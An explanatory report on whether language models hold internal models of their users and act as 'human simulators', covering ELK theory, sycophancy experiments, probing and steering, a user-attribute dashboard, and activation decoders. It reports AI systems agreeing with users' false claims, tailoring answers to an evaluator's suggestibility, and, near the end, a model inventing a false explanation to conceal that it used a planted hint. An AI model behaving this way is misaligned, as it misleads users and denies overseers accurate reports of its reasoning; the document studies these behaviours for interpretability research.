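# Language Models' Internal Representations of Their Users, and Whether They Act as Human Simulators

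## Background: the human simulator and the model's picture of its user

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then tune to answer people's requests. A message to a chatbot built on such a model contains information about the user as well as a request. Vocabulary can suggest the user's education, a mention of night shifts can suggest a job, and a phrase like "I'm fairly sure that" shows a belief. Some of this information is present in the numbers that the network computes while it processes the message, where researchers can detect it and in some cases change it. The user model is the part of this information that the network can use when it answers. ("The model" on its own means the language model.) A single property in the user model, such as age, expertise or a belief, is a user attribute.

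Much of this is useful. A pharmacist and a ten-year-old who ask about the same medicine should get different explanations. The concern is that the user's beliefs could affect the substance of an answer as well as its wording. If a network represents what its user believes and outputs that belief instead of the answer its own processing supports, the user may mistake their own belief for new information. In 2021, a year before ChatGPT, researchers described this kind of failure in a hypothetical system and called it the human simulator. It is an open question whether the user models inside today's language models are a real case of it.

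### The vault, the predictor and the reporter

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which researches the theory of AI alignment. In its toy scenario, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One component, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge how good the predicted footage looks, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage they would judge favourably.

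Some action sequences look good on camera even though the diamond has been stolen. A thief might swap it for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. People watching the footage cannot tell, but the predictor could hardly forecast that footage correctly unless its computation reflected the tampering, because the tampering produces the footage. In that limited sense, the predictor "knows" about the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a system to report what it knows when humans cannot check the answer.

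The obvious approach is to add a second output to the network, called the reporter, that answers plain questions ("Is the diamond still on the pedestal?") from the predictor's internal state. Developers would train it on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and people can tell what happened from the footage and the AI's actions, and hope that it also answers honestly in hard cases.

Christiano and colleagues describe two very different reporters that pass this training equally well. To make the difference exact, they suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables joined by arrows that show which depends on which. Given some observations, one can use the net to compute the probability of each value of the other variables. The predictor's net might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while the human's net has one for where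 the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The direct translator finds the diamond among those points and sets the human's variable to match. The human simulator takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor. It performs inference in the human's Bayes net from those observations and answers as a person who had seen them would.

In an appendix the same authors write both reporters out as short programs, for a world that follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life (a grid of cells that live or die depending on their neighbours). The programs reduce to two sums. Let P(w) be the probability that the predictor gives to a possible history w of the world. Let T(x, w) be 1 if claim x is true in that history and 0 if it is false. Let o(w) be what a human would observe in that history, and H(x | o(w)) the probability that the human would then give to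 x. Summing over all histories w:

Direct translator's answer = Σ P(w) · T(x, w)

Human simulator's answer = Σ P(w) · H(x | o(w))

Only the second factor differs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the predictor assigns 95% probability to a history in which a thief takes the diamond and fakes the footage, and 5% to one in which the diamond is safe. The footage is identical in both, and anyone who watched it would be 98% sure that the diamond is safe. When asked whether the diamond is in the vault, the direct translator answers 5% and the human simulator answers 98%. In the training cases, the footage reveals the truth, so H is close to T and the two sums are nearly equal.

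That is why training does not rule out the human simulator. Both reporters give identical answers on the training set if the human labellers never err, so they have identical loss, the error score that training drives down. If the labellers do err, the human simulator has lower loss because it reproduces their mistakes. Christiano and colleagues examine several ways to make training favour the other reporter, and find a counterexample to each of the simpler ones.

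Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned the argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it gives the value that is most probable according to the system's own picture of the world, and they use the term "evaluation simulator" because the judge need not be human. If the judge makes mistakes in a learnable pattern during training, every system that performs optimally by the judge's standard under every change of circumstances is an evaluation simulator. If the judge makes no mistakes in training but would make one on some case outside it, training may still produce an evaluation simulator, provided the method has no preference among equally capable systems. This second result does not establish how likely that outcome is. The proofs also assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables. The theorems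 limit what training on behaviour can guarantee, but no current language model performs optimally under every change of circumstances, so finding out what a particular chatbot has learned requires examining its internals.

### Sycophancy, and why it resembles the failure

In a chatbot, the network that represents the world also produces the answer, so there is no separate reporter. Because that network learned from text that people wrote, it has had to represent people too. Christiano and colleagues partly anticipated this. They note that a good predictor needs a model of human behaviour anyway, and that a reporter trained jointly with it would almost inevitably reuse that model. They set this case aside because a reporter that models humans from scratch seemed the harder problem. For language models, the reuse case is the interesting one because the network might already represent the human's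 beliefs somewhere a researcher could find them.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to language models. It cites earlier experiments in which a network's internal signals predicted whether a claim was true even when its output text was misleading. It also treats sycophancy as a typical product of flawed feedback, because agreeing with the user is a simple habit that earns a good deal of reward.

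Sycophancy means shifting an answer towards what the user believes or wants, away from what the model would otherwise say. Agreement is not always sycophantic, because the user may be right. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) illustrates this with short dialogues. If the user believes that 18 − 12 is 6 and the model answers 6, that is genuine agreement. If the user believes it is 5 and the model answers 6, the model has correctly disagreed. If the model gets 6 unaided but answers 5 to match the user, that is sycophantic agreement. The paper labels praise ("That's a truly insightful question") separately, since praise can accompany a right answer. Excessive validation or flattery where no factual answer is involved is called social sycophancy.

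This report's standard example comes from *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026). Asked a multiple-choice science question with no further comment, a model correctly picks helium. When the researchers add a sentence in which the user says the answer is (B), hydrogen, the model picks hydrogen. They kept only questions on which the model switched, so the example does not show how common the behaviour is. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) had already reported the same behaviour, with results that ignorance does not explain. All but the smallest model tested rejected false sums close to 100% of the time, but all of them tended to switch once the user endorsed the false sum.

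As in the vault example, the system has what it needs for the right answer, a human holds a false belief, and the output matches that belief. But the parallel so far is only in the output, and other processes would also produce "hydrogen". The network might use the user's remark as evidence about chemistry, favour whichever option the prompt mentioned last, or generally agree with whatever follows "I believe". None of these requires the network to represent hydrogen as something that this user believes.

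In the vault example, labelling errors push training towards the human simulator. The nearest equivalent for chatbots is a rater who rewards agreement with a false claim. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in three datasets of human preferences. It counted agreement as sycophantic only where the context called for correction or resistance, and used a language model as grader, which matched the majority label of three human annotators on about 92% of 299 test items. In HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowdworkers' choices, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on anonymous responses, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries. The gap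 was often largest where agreement was appropriate. But on invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators leaned slightly the other way. The pressure towards sycophancy therefore exists only among some groups of raters and for some kinds of claim, but that may be enough to produce a human simulator if the pattern is regular enough for a network to learn.

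The same researchers found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. Each test message already contained a claim by the user and an invitation to agree with it, so the profile added to an existing pressure to agree. Some of the effect is not specific to the user, because conversations with a different persona also raised agreement.

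A small training experiment by Harris and colleagues comes closer to the idea of simulating a judge. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right, and rewarded wrongful agreement to varying degrees. Each prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was. When the prompt described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, the model wrongly agreed in 21.6% of cases, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without such descriptions. The model learned to follow the description in six of nine training runs. In those runs, its answer depended on who was supposed to be judging it, but the prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was, so the model did not have to infer anything about the evaluator.

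### Reading and editing activations

To study more than a model's outputs, researchers examine the numbers it computes along the way. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes a long list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta that researchers often use). Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. The numbers at each layer and token are called activations, and the running total that all layers read from and add to is called the residual stream. Within the layers, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. The model produces its answer at the last token of the prompt, so a user's earlier remark can affect the answer only if attention heads carry information from the remark to that token.

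A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whether the user is an expert, from a model's activations. To train one, a researcher collects conversations in which the property is known and records the activations h at one layer. The researcher then fits weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is high when the property holds and low when it does not. If the probe also classifies new conversations correctly, the activations contain information about the property.

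A model's activations may contain information about the user that the model doesn't use. A network that has processed the words "as a nurse" will carry some trace of them, and a probe can detect that trace whether or not it affects an answer. Comparing the probe with a text-only baseline, a classifier that sees only the words of the conversation, shows how much the probe adds to what can be learned from the text. Chen and colleagues use another common check, in which they shuffle the labels, retrain the probe and measure the accuracy it reaches by chance. Both checks guard against overrating the probe, but neither shows that the network relies on the information.

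A probe can also detect something other than what its name suggests. In the helium example, the user's opinion and the model's final answer are both hydrogen, so a probe that finds "hydrogen" in the activations could be detecting either. Chen and colleagues make this criticism of earlier sycophancy studies, which found attention heads that predict sycophancy but rarely distinguished heads that carry the user's opinion from heads that output the answer.

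To show that a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to intervene on its activations. In steering, they add a vector to the activations during a run, replacing h with h + αv, where v is the direction that represents the property (often the probe's own weights) and α sets the strength. If the answers then change in the expected way, the direction has some influence on them. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) applies this method to conversations in which a user disputes a correct answer. Probes identified the attention heads associated with the model backing down, and steering those heads made it back down less often. A large enough push in any direction disturbs the output, so the result means little without a comparison push of the same size in an unrelated direction. Even with that comparison, steering can put the network into a state that no real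 conversation would produce.

Activation patching stays closer to states that do occur. The researcher runs the model twice, once on the plain question and once with the user's opinion added, and copies activations from the plain run into the other at a chosen layer and token. If helium comes back, the copied activations matter for the switch. Chen and colleagues put a number on this. For each run they take Δ, the network's raw score for the correct answer minus its raw score for the user's answer, and compute

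Recovery = (Δ patched − Δ with opinion) / (Δ plain − Δ with opinion)

A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the original preference. If Δ is 4 in the plain run, −2 with the opinion and 1 after the patch (again invented numbers), recovery is 3/6, or one half. A patch carries over everything that differs between the two runs at that point, so patching is more reliable for finding where an effect passes through than for identifying what information is passing. It therefore works best together with probing.

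### Four conditions for a human simulator

Christiano and colleagues define the human simulator by what it computes. Nobody can tell whether a network with billions of parameters meets this definition just by inspecting it, but experiments can check the definition's consequences. The four conditions below are the standard for judging the experiments in later sections. They derive from the 2021 report, which does not propose them as a test, and they leave aside the objection that a chatbot's user is not the person who labelled its training data.

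1. Content. The user model represents what the person believes about the question, and not only who the person is. The human simulator fills in variables such as "the diamond is in the vault", which are claims about the world as the human sees it. A representation of the user as a ten-year-old can change an answer a great deal, by making it shorter and simpler, without containing any belief about the matter in hand.

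2. Separation. The user's belief is distinct from the model's own answer. The two reporters in the vault come apart only when the human would believe one thing and the predictor represents another, so a network that simulates its user has to hold both. The informative cases are those where the user is wrong and the model still answers correctly. If a probe can read "hydrogen" as the user's belief while the model is answering "helium", it is not just reading the upcoming answer.

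3. Causal use. Editing the represented belief changes the answer, and edits of equal size elsewhere do not. The human simulator's answer is computed from the human's belief, as the formula above shows, whereas a network might represent what its user thinks and ignore it when answering. Steering and patching test this directly. The change also has to be the right one: an edit from "believes hydrogen" to "believes oxygen" should move the answer towards oxygen, and not merely make it worse.

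4. Inference. The user model covers beliefs that the person never stated, worked out from what they could see and know. Nobody in the vault announces that the diamond is safe. The simulator gets there by running the human's reasoning on the human's evidence, and this is what makes it a simulator. Imagine a user who mentions having learned astronomy from a 1995 textbook and asks how many planets the solar system has. Such a person probably believes nine, since astronomers reclassified Pluto only in 2006. A human simulator would answer nine, although the number appears nowhere in the conversation. The helium example cannot test this condition, because the user says what the answer is and the network has only to copy it.

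## A dashboard that shows and edits what the model infers about the user

Applying the four conditions requires first finding a user model in a network's activations. An early proposal to look for one came from interface design research. In *The System Model and the User Model*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) argued that chatbots should have dashboards, as cars do, to show how the network currently represents its user and itself. Their main example comes from Portuguese, which usually forces a speaker to choose a gender for the person they address. In one conversation, ChatGPT used masculine forms for the user, even while helping to pick clothes for a formal event, then switched to feminine forms when the user mentioned wearing a dress. Viégas and Wattenberg guessed that the network contained a feature for the user's gender, and that the mention of a dress had flipped it.

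They acknowledged that this proved little. They wrote that any system that had absorbed the statistics of its training text would behave the same way, even a giant Markov chain (a program that only tallies which words tend to follow which). They called their argument "tentative and untested", and they had found no specific evidence of a user model in any large system. They thought such a model might explain sycophancy and might include the user's mental state, but they expected its most important parts to be simpler facts, such as age or nationality. The experiment that followed looked for these simpler facts.

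### Four attributes and two kinds of probe

Chen, Wu and colleagues built the dashboard, with Viégas and Wattenberg as advisers, and described it in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). (The helium example comes from a different paper, whose first author is also called Chen.) They used LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, because probing requires access to activations. They divided four user attributes into classes: age (child, adolescent, adult, older adult), gender (male, female), education (some schooling, high school, college or more) and socioeconomic status (lower, middle, upper). They also tried a non-binary class, but dropped it because the training conversations and the resulting classifiers confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

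Training a probe requires conversations with users whose attributes are known. The team found no suitable collection of real ones, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write both sides of 13,900 conversations, averaging 7.5 turns each. The instructions named the user's attribute and asked for a conversation that reflected it, and some allowed the user to state it outright. As a check, GPT-4 guessed the attribute from the finished text. Its guesses matched the assigned labels 88% of the time for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status, but it could not determine a user's education unless the user had stated it.

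The team then trained two kinds of probe on activations from different tokens. For the reading probes, they added an unfinished sentence in the chatbot's voice, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the activations at its last token. For the control probes, they recorded the activations at the last token of the user's message, just before the model begins its answer. Both kinds have a separate probe for each class at each layer.

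At the best layer, the reading probes picked the right class in 94% to 98% of held-out conversations, and the control probes in 91% to 96%. Accuracy generally rose in deeper layers, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that the probes were not simply picking up the raw text. The reading probes also did much better than asking LLaMa2Chat directly, which declined to guess the user's gender in 88% of conversations. In one refusal that the researchers traced through the network, the intermediate layers pointed to the correct gender, but the last two layers overrode it.

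Real people might not write like role-played ones, so the team also tested the gender probes on Reddit users, without further training. For each of 3,044 people, they put five comments into the prompt. The reading probe reached 85% balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on men and on women. The control probe reached 70%.

### From a button to a vector

The dashboard, named TalkTuner, sits beside the chat window. For each attribute, it shows the most probable class and a percentage, and arrow buttons let the user pin a class at 100% or 0%. When someone pins "female" at 100%, the software has the network regenerate its answer without changing the text of the conversation. At ten of the network's 40 layers (20 to 29), the software adds 8v to the activations at the last token, where v is the direction given by the control probe's weights for "female". It repeats the addition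 for each new token. Pinning a class at 100% therefore applies a change of fixed size and does not make the network's inference certain.

To test these pushes, Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions for each attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated two answers to each question under opposite pushes, for example one towards "older adult" and one towards "adolescent". GPT-4 then picked the answer that was more targeted to a given kind of user. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With the control probes' vectors, GPT-4 was right in 100% of cases for age, 93% for gender, 100% for education and 97% for socioeconomic status. With pushes of the same length along the reading probes' weights, it was right in 90%, 80%, 87% and 93% of cases, in the same order.

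The probes that were better at detecting an attribute were worse at changing it. The team's plots for age suggest why. Shifting the activations along the reading probe's weights moved them outside the range that real inputs produce, while a suitable shift along the control probe's weights kept them inside it.

Some of the changes were matters of taste or budget. As the researchers pushed the model harder towards inferring high socioeconomic status, it suggested more expensive cars and New York apartments. Other changes introduced factual errors. When asked how to get from Los Angeles to Hawaii, the model at first offered both direct and connecting flights, but after a push towards low status, it falsely claimed that there were no direct flights.

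The education vector had a similar effect on the model's answer to a question about the central dogma of molecular biology, which describes how genetic information passes from DNA to RNA to proteins. When pushed towards "college", the model gave a correct outline. When pushed towards "some schooling", it gave a simple but wrong answer, which described a delivery boy carrying messages between kids and said that a new cell makes a copy of itself called a protein.

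### The user study

Nineteen people tried the system, 11 women and 8 men. All held degrees, and 16 were students or researchers. Each asked for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan, using a plain chat window for one task, the dashboard for another and the dashboard with its controls for the third. After six turns, the dashboard matched what participants had said about their age, gender and education 78% of the time. Averaged over all turns, it was correct more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). It showed one woman, who wrote that she owned no dresses, as a man with some schooling. Chen and colleagues caution that the sample may be too small for the difference between men and women to be statistically significant.

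Participants wanted to keep both the display (average rating 6.11 out of 7) and the controls (6.00), although five found it uncomfortable to see what the system inferred about them. Nearly half identified biased answers. One participant, who was planning a ten-day trip to the Maldives, set his socioeconomic status to low and got an eight-day itinerary. Three found that the chatbot gave more detailed answers after they pinned their gender to male.

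The dashboard's mistakes help show whether the network uses what the probe detects. A man whom the dashboard showed as female kept getting suggestions for dresses. Chen and colleagues saw several cases like this, in which the probe was wrong about the user but consistent with the chatbot's behaviour, as one would expect if the probe tracks something the network acts on. However, they give no count, and once the chatbot had suggested a dress, the suggestion was part of the text that the probe read next, so it may have influenced later readings.

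### The same accuracy from the words alone

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compared the probes with a text-only baseline, a classifier given only the words, word pairs and short strings of letters in each conversation, weighted by how distinctive they were. This baseline did about as well as the probes.

| Attribute | Words only (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
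| Gender | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe scores within the text-only baseline's margin of error. Every control probe scores below the baseline, though the difference is within the margin of error for gender and socioeconomic status.

Garg calls the text-only score the floor and the best possible score the ceiling, which is set at 1 here. The gap between them is the headroom, and a probe's adjusted score is the share of that gap which it covers:

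(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For the gender reading probe, this is (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92), or 0.25 (Garg reports 0.27, from unrounded figures). The probe therefore recovers about a quarter of what the words-only classifier missed. When the headroom is this small, a difference of a few points can change the score a lot. The control probe for education, for example, scores −1.17 although it is only four points below the floor. Garg therefore relies on the direct comparison instead.

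Some probes do well by this method. Earlier researchers trained probes to predict the coordinates of places around the world from the activations of Llama-2-70B. Predicting from the spelling of the place names explains 0.61 of the variance, which sets the floor. The probes explain 0.91, which covers 77% of the gap between the floor and a perfect score.

The classifier did just as well when it saw only the user's turns, so the role-played users' own words were enough to reveal their attributes. When Garg trained it on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on LLaMa2Chat's, accuracy fell to 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status, so part of what it had learned was GPT-3.5's writing habits.

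These results also weaken the argument based on depth. Attention heads need some layers to move information from the user's words to the last token, so accuracy would rise with depth even if the network only gathered revealing words there.

Garg does not conclude that LLaMa2Chat has no user model. The conversations were meant to reveal the attribute, so almost any method would score well on them, and the accuracies can't show whether LLaMa2Chat has a user model. The Reddit result is harder to attribute to wording, because the reading probe scored 85% on real people's comments after training only on synthetic ones. But neither paper reports the words-only classifier's accuracy on those comments, so we don't know how much the activations added.

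A stronger test would train the probe on text that lacks the cues found in the test conversations. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) did this with three newer open models. The researchers trained probes only on users' introductions, which either stated an attribute ("Hello I am a 16-year-old") or gave no information. They then applied the probes to conversations in which users never stated the attribute but mentioned things stereotypically linked to a group, such as beer for men or miso soup for Asian people.

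The probes' predictions shifted towards the stereotyped groups, especially for gender and race, and for some groups they did so even when the user had introduced themselves differently. A classifier that had seen only the words of the introductions would have no reason to connect beer with men, so that link must come from what the network had learned. The shift is therefore better evidence of inference than the dashboard's accuracies.

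Neplenbroek and colleagues added an unfinished sentence ("I think the gender of this user is") before reading the activations, and the dashboard's reading probes rely on the same kind of sentence. This limits both methods, because a network may infer a user's gender when a sentence calls for it without having done so when the user asked where to buy beer. The control probes avoid this problem by reading the activations where the network starts its answer, but they scored below the words-only classifier.

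### What the steering results still show

The reanalysis does not affect the steering results, which show that the vectors change the answers in the expected direction. The conversation is the same whichever way the model is steered, so its wording cannot explain why the answers differ. Even the weakest result, 24 correct out of 30 for the gender reading probe, would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. General disruption cannot explain it either, because GPT-4 would do no better than chance at judging two equally garbled answers.

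The tests behind these success rates had limited experimental controls. They compared only the control and reading vectors at equal strength, and both of those target the same attribute. Chen and colleagues report no steering of the same strength in a random direction, a control that *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) includes when it steers user attributes in newer models. GPT-4 also never compared a steered answer with an unsteered one, so a pair could pass even if steering towards "adolescent" worked and steering towards "older adult" did nothing.

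It is also unclear what each vector represents. When pushed towards "some schooling", the model explained supply and demand through toys and added emojis, as if to a small child. That class covers people who have not reached high school, most of whom are children, so the education vector may partly be an age vector. Testing the education vector on the age questions would have helped settle this. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the attributes were independent inside the network.

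A vector might also represent how to reply rather than who the user is. In the training conversations, "this user is a child" and "write simply" nearly always go together, so a vector for either would pass GPT-4's test. In the answers about cars, the reading vector for "upper class" added luxury brands but did not change the greeting, while the control vector also changed the greeting to "Good day to you, sir/madam". This suggests that control vectors may mix the two, and that some of their advantage may come from changing the style of the reply.

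Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, show that a steering vector can appear to work without mainly controlling the intended concept. They built vectors to shift four models' judgements of behaviour between "taboo", "normal" and "expected", using multiple-choice questions in which A, B and C stood for the three labels. They then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. In all five reassignments, steering favoured the old letter more strongly than the intended meaning, even after they subtracted the effect of random vectors of equal length. On another dataset of social judgements, steering mostly followed the meaning, so each vector needs its own test.

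The dashboard's answers are free text, so the letters are not a concern there, but a similar check is to test the same vector on a different task. An informal write-up, *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, did roughly this with Llama-3.2-3B and 600 of the dashboard's age conversations. When asked to name the user's age group, the model mostly said "child", whoever the user was. Steering towards the correct group made it right more often. Steering also helped when the model had to answer with a random six-character code assigned to each group, so the vector was not merely making the word "child" more likely.

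This is some evidence that the vector carries information about the user, but the model was small and the write-up describes no random control. The model's advice also barely changed. When steered towards "child" and asked about managing money, it still recommended automating savings and paying off high-interest debt.

### Who the user is, and what the user believes

The dashboard does not meet the content condition, because all four attributes describe who the user is, not what the user believes about the question. The Hawaii answer resembles the failure in the vault, since the model denied a fact that it had stated before the push. But a human simulator would repeat the user's own mistakes, and nothing suggests that people with little money believe there are no direct flights to Hawaii. The model may have turned "too expensive for this user" into "not available", which is a harmful error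 but not a report of what the user thinks.

None of the 120 test questions was designed to check whether the model changes a factual answer to match what the user probably believes. The researchers could have used the dashboard to test this by pinning the age to "child", asking who brings the presents at Christmas, and seeing whether the answer changed from parents to Father Christmas. The separation condition applies only if the model represents the user's beliefs.

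The steering results partly support causal use, but only for attributes, and the tests did not include the unrelated push that the condition requires. The dashboard also showed some inference, since it assigned people a gender they had not stated, and Neplenbroek and colleagues give firmer evidence that networks make such guesses. But a model can guess that someone is a child without working out what a child would believe about the question.

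In an updated essay, *Dashboards for AI* (2025), Viégas and Wattenberg cite the dashboard as a sign that finding and using such features "may be realizable". They still say only that a user model may sometimes include the user's mental state, which the dashboard's probes did not test for.

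## Decoders that answer questions about the inferred user

The dashboard needed a separate probe for every class of every attribute, and its makers trained those probes on the attributes users were supposed to have. But a model can be wrong about its user, and its answers then reflect that mistake. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems. The researchers, at Transluce, an organisation that develops tools for inspecting AI systems, trained one language model to answer questions about another model's picture of its user. They judged the answers by how that other model then behaved.

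### Revealed belief

Suppose a user asks where to renew a driver's licence, and the chatbot sends them to the Kanda renewal centre in Tokyo. It has treated them as someone who lives in Japan, whether or not they do. Choi and colleagues call this the model's revealed belief: what it takes to be true of its user, as judged from how it answers follow-up requests. (The belief is the model's, about the user. It is not something the user believes.)

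To measure it, they add a follow-up request to a conversation and let the model answer several times. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, then reads each answer and picks from a list the value of the attribute that the answer assumed, with "none of the above" as an option. They repeat the question with the options in different orders. With N answers and m orderings, the probability of a value a is

p(a) = (1 / Nm) Σ (judge's probability for a)

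and the most probable value is the revealed belief.

A decoder has to pass two tests. The consistency test checks whether its answer about the user matches the revealed belief. A match could be just a correlation, so the control test changes the activations until the decoder gives a different answer, then checks whether the model's behaviour changes too. For example, if the decoder's answer changes from "female" to "male", the model's advice on formal outfits should change from women's clothes to men's. Choi and colleagues accept that a decoder could pass both tests without having found the model's "true" representation of the user. They say that representation may not even be well defined, so they settle for predicting behaviour.

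### Training a copy of the model to read activations

The training data, called SynthSys, covers 80 user attributes with 3 to 20 values each. Each example pairs a system prompt (text a developer places before the conversation) with a user's question. In one example, the system prompt includes the detail that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user asks how many calories to eat per day.

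The team kept a pair only if the model's revealed belief matched the system prompt and was stronger than without the prompt. The second requirement matters because models have default assumptions, such as that a user lives in the United States. The team kept 78,964 of 399,232 pairs for Llama-3.1-8B and 109,514 of 421,632 for the larger Llama-3.1-70B. For most of the discarded pairs, then, either the pair was poor or the model did not clearly act on what the system prompt told it. Two stronger models rechecked the remaining pairs and wrote questions and answers about the user for each.

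The decoder starts as a copy of the model under study. The team runs the original model on a conversation and records its activations on the tokens of the user's message. They then give the copy one placeholder token for each recorded token, followed by a question such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?", and overwrite the placeholders' activations with the recorded ones. Training adjusts a small set of added weights until the copy answers correctly. The technique, LatentQA, comes from earlier work on decoding activations in general.

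The recording leaves out the system prompt, so the decoder cannot read the answer there. The question about calories is worded the same however often the user exercises, so a text-only baseline given only that question would have almost no information about the answer, unlike the baseline that matched the dashboard's probes. Attention heads must have carried the information from the system prompt to the user's message. This safeguard applies only to SynthSys, because in the other two test sets the users' own messages contain the clues.

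### Real conversations

One of those test sets, SelfDescribe, consists of stereotyped self-descriptions that hint at a user's gender, country, occupation or religion. For example, one user says they cannot start the day without a bowl of kimchi stew. Each user then asks for an imaginary Wikipedia infobox about themselves, and the model's entries show its revealed belief about the user.

The other, PRISM, is an existing collection of real people's conversations with chatbots, along with their answers to a survey about themselves. Measuring revealed beliefs was much harder here because the clues were faint and the follow-up requests skewed the results. For example, when the team asked for a story about the user, the main character was almost always a woman. Only the requests for an infobox and an obituary worked, and only for gender in the 8B model. The team kept the conversations in which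 both requests produced the same gender.

On these, the decoder matched the user's stated gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a probe trained on users' stated genders did. Such a probe, like the dashboard's, learns to predict the user's actual attributes, but predicting a chatbot's behaviour requires knowing what the chatbot has inferred about the user, including its errors.

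These are modest accuracies for an attribute with two common values. The 73% is also hard to judge because Choi and colleagues do not state how evenly the model's revealed beliefs were split between men and women. For the 70B model, they could compare the decoder's answers only with the survey, and it scored 47%, about what guessing male or female at random would give. Asking the model directly was far less accurate, at 26% for an open question and 6% for multiple choice. Choi and colleagues suggest that direct questions may become less reliable as models become more capable, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

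Asking the model directly often worked well for less sensitive attributes. For country, occupation and religion in SelfDescribe, asking the 8B model worked better than using a decoder trained without the test attributes.

### Steering through the decoder

For the control test, the team picked a target value, such as Lebanon for a user the model had inferred to be Swiss. GPT-5.1 wrote ten questions about the user, with answers that fit the target. The team adjusted the recorded activations in 20 small steps, each making the decoder more likely to give those answers. They then put the adjusted activations back into the original model and looked at what it wrote.

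In the 8B model, a decoder that reads every layer was not clearly better or worse at reading than one that reads only layer 15, a middle layer. Information can stay in the residual stream from one layer to the next, so a decoder may need only one copy. Steering with the all-layer decoder usually moved the model's behaviour to the target. Steering with the single-layer decoder changed the decoder's own answer just as readily, but moved the model's behaviour much less.

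Choi and colleagues do not explain this difference. An edit at layer 15 may come too late, after attention heads in earlier layers have passed unedited information to the tokens where the answer begins. Alternatively, the 20 steps may find whatever change most easily flips the decoder's answer, even if the original model does not use it. Results from a third decoder favour the second explanation. This decoder read the keys and values at every layer, which attention heads use to pass information between tokens. Editing them can affect all the information that later tokens receive from the user's message, yet these edits steered the model no better than those made with the single-layer decoder.

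A decoder trained on an earlier, more general dataset read SelfDescribe almost perfectly but steered worse than the one trained on SynthSys, so accurate reading does not guarantee effective steering.

The steering tests also covered a narrow range of behaviour. All of them used SelfDescribe, and for gender the team measured only how likely the model was to write the target word straight after "gender =" in an infobox. The dashboard's vectors changed advice on travel and cars, which a user would be more likely to notice.

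The team then edited the model without using the decoder. They traced which neurons, the individual units inside a layer, had the most influence when the model filled in a particular country, and selected 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. They pushed each set towards extreme values, at nine strengths, while the model processed the user's message. Stronger pushes made the model more likely to write the target country, and the decoder's answer tracked this change fairly closely, although it had not been trained on such edits.

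The single-layer decoder tracked these edits as well as the all-layer decoder did. This again suggests that layer 15 contains enough information for reading, and that the single-layer decoder fails at steering because an optimiser can find changes that affect the decoder's answer and little else.

### Showing what the decoder worked from

A decoder's answer, such as "female", doesn't show what it was based on. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi et al., 2025) makes the answer easier to check by placing an encoder between the decoder and the model it reads, Llama-3.1-8B. For each token, the encoder reduces the model's activations to 16 active concepts from a dictionary of 32,768. The encoder doesn't see the question, and the decoder must answer from those concepts alone. The two first train together on web text, learning to predict what follows a short passage from the model's activations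 on it. The decoder then trains on 78 of the SynthSys attributes, with gender and age held out for testing.

After training on 36 million tokens of web text, the new decoder did about as well on questions about the user's gender and age as one that received the full activations. In one example, the system prompt implied that the user was a man, and the user asked about signs of hormonal imbalance. The active concepts included the names Jeff and Luis, which appear nowhere in the conversation.

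The same researchers tested whether a decoder could report something that the model concealed. They asked Llama-3.1-8B for the 9,950th to 9,999th prime numbers and confirmed that it had not memorised them. They then repeated the questions with the answer included in the user's message as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked the model whether it had used a shortcut, it tended to make up a clever mathematical trick as its explanation. The decoders tended to mention the hint, and a version that bypassed the 16-concept limit did best.

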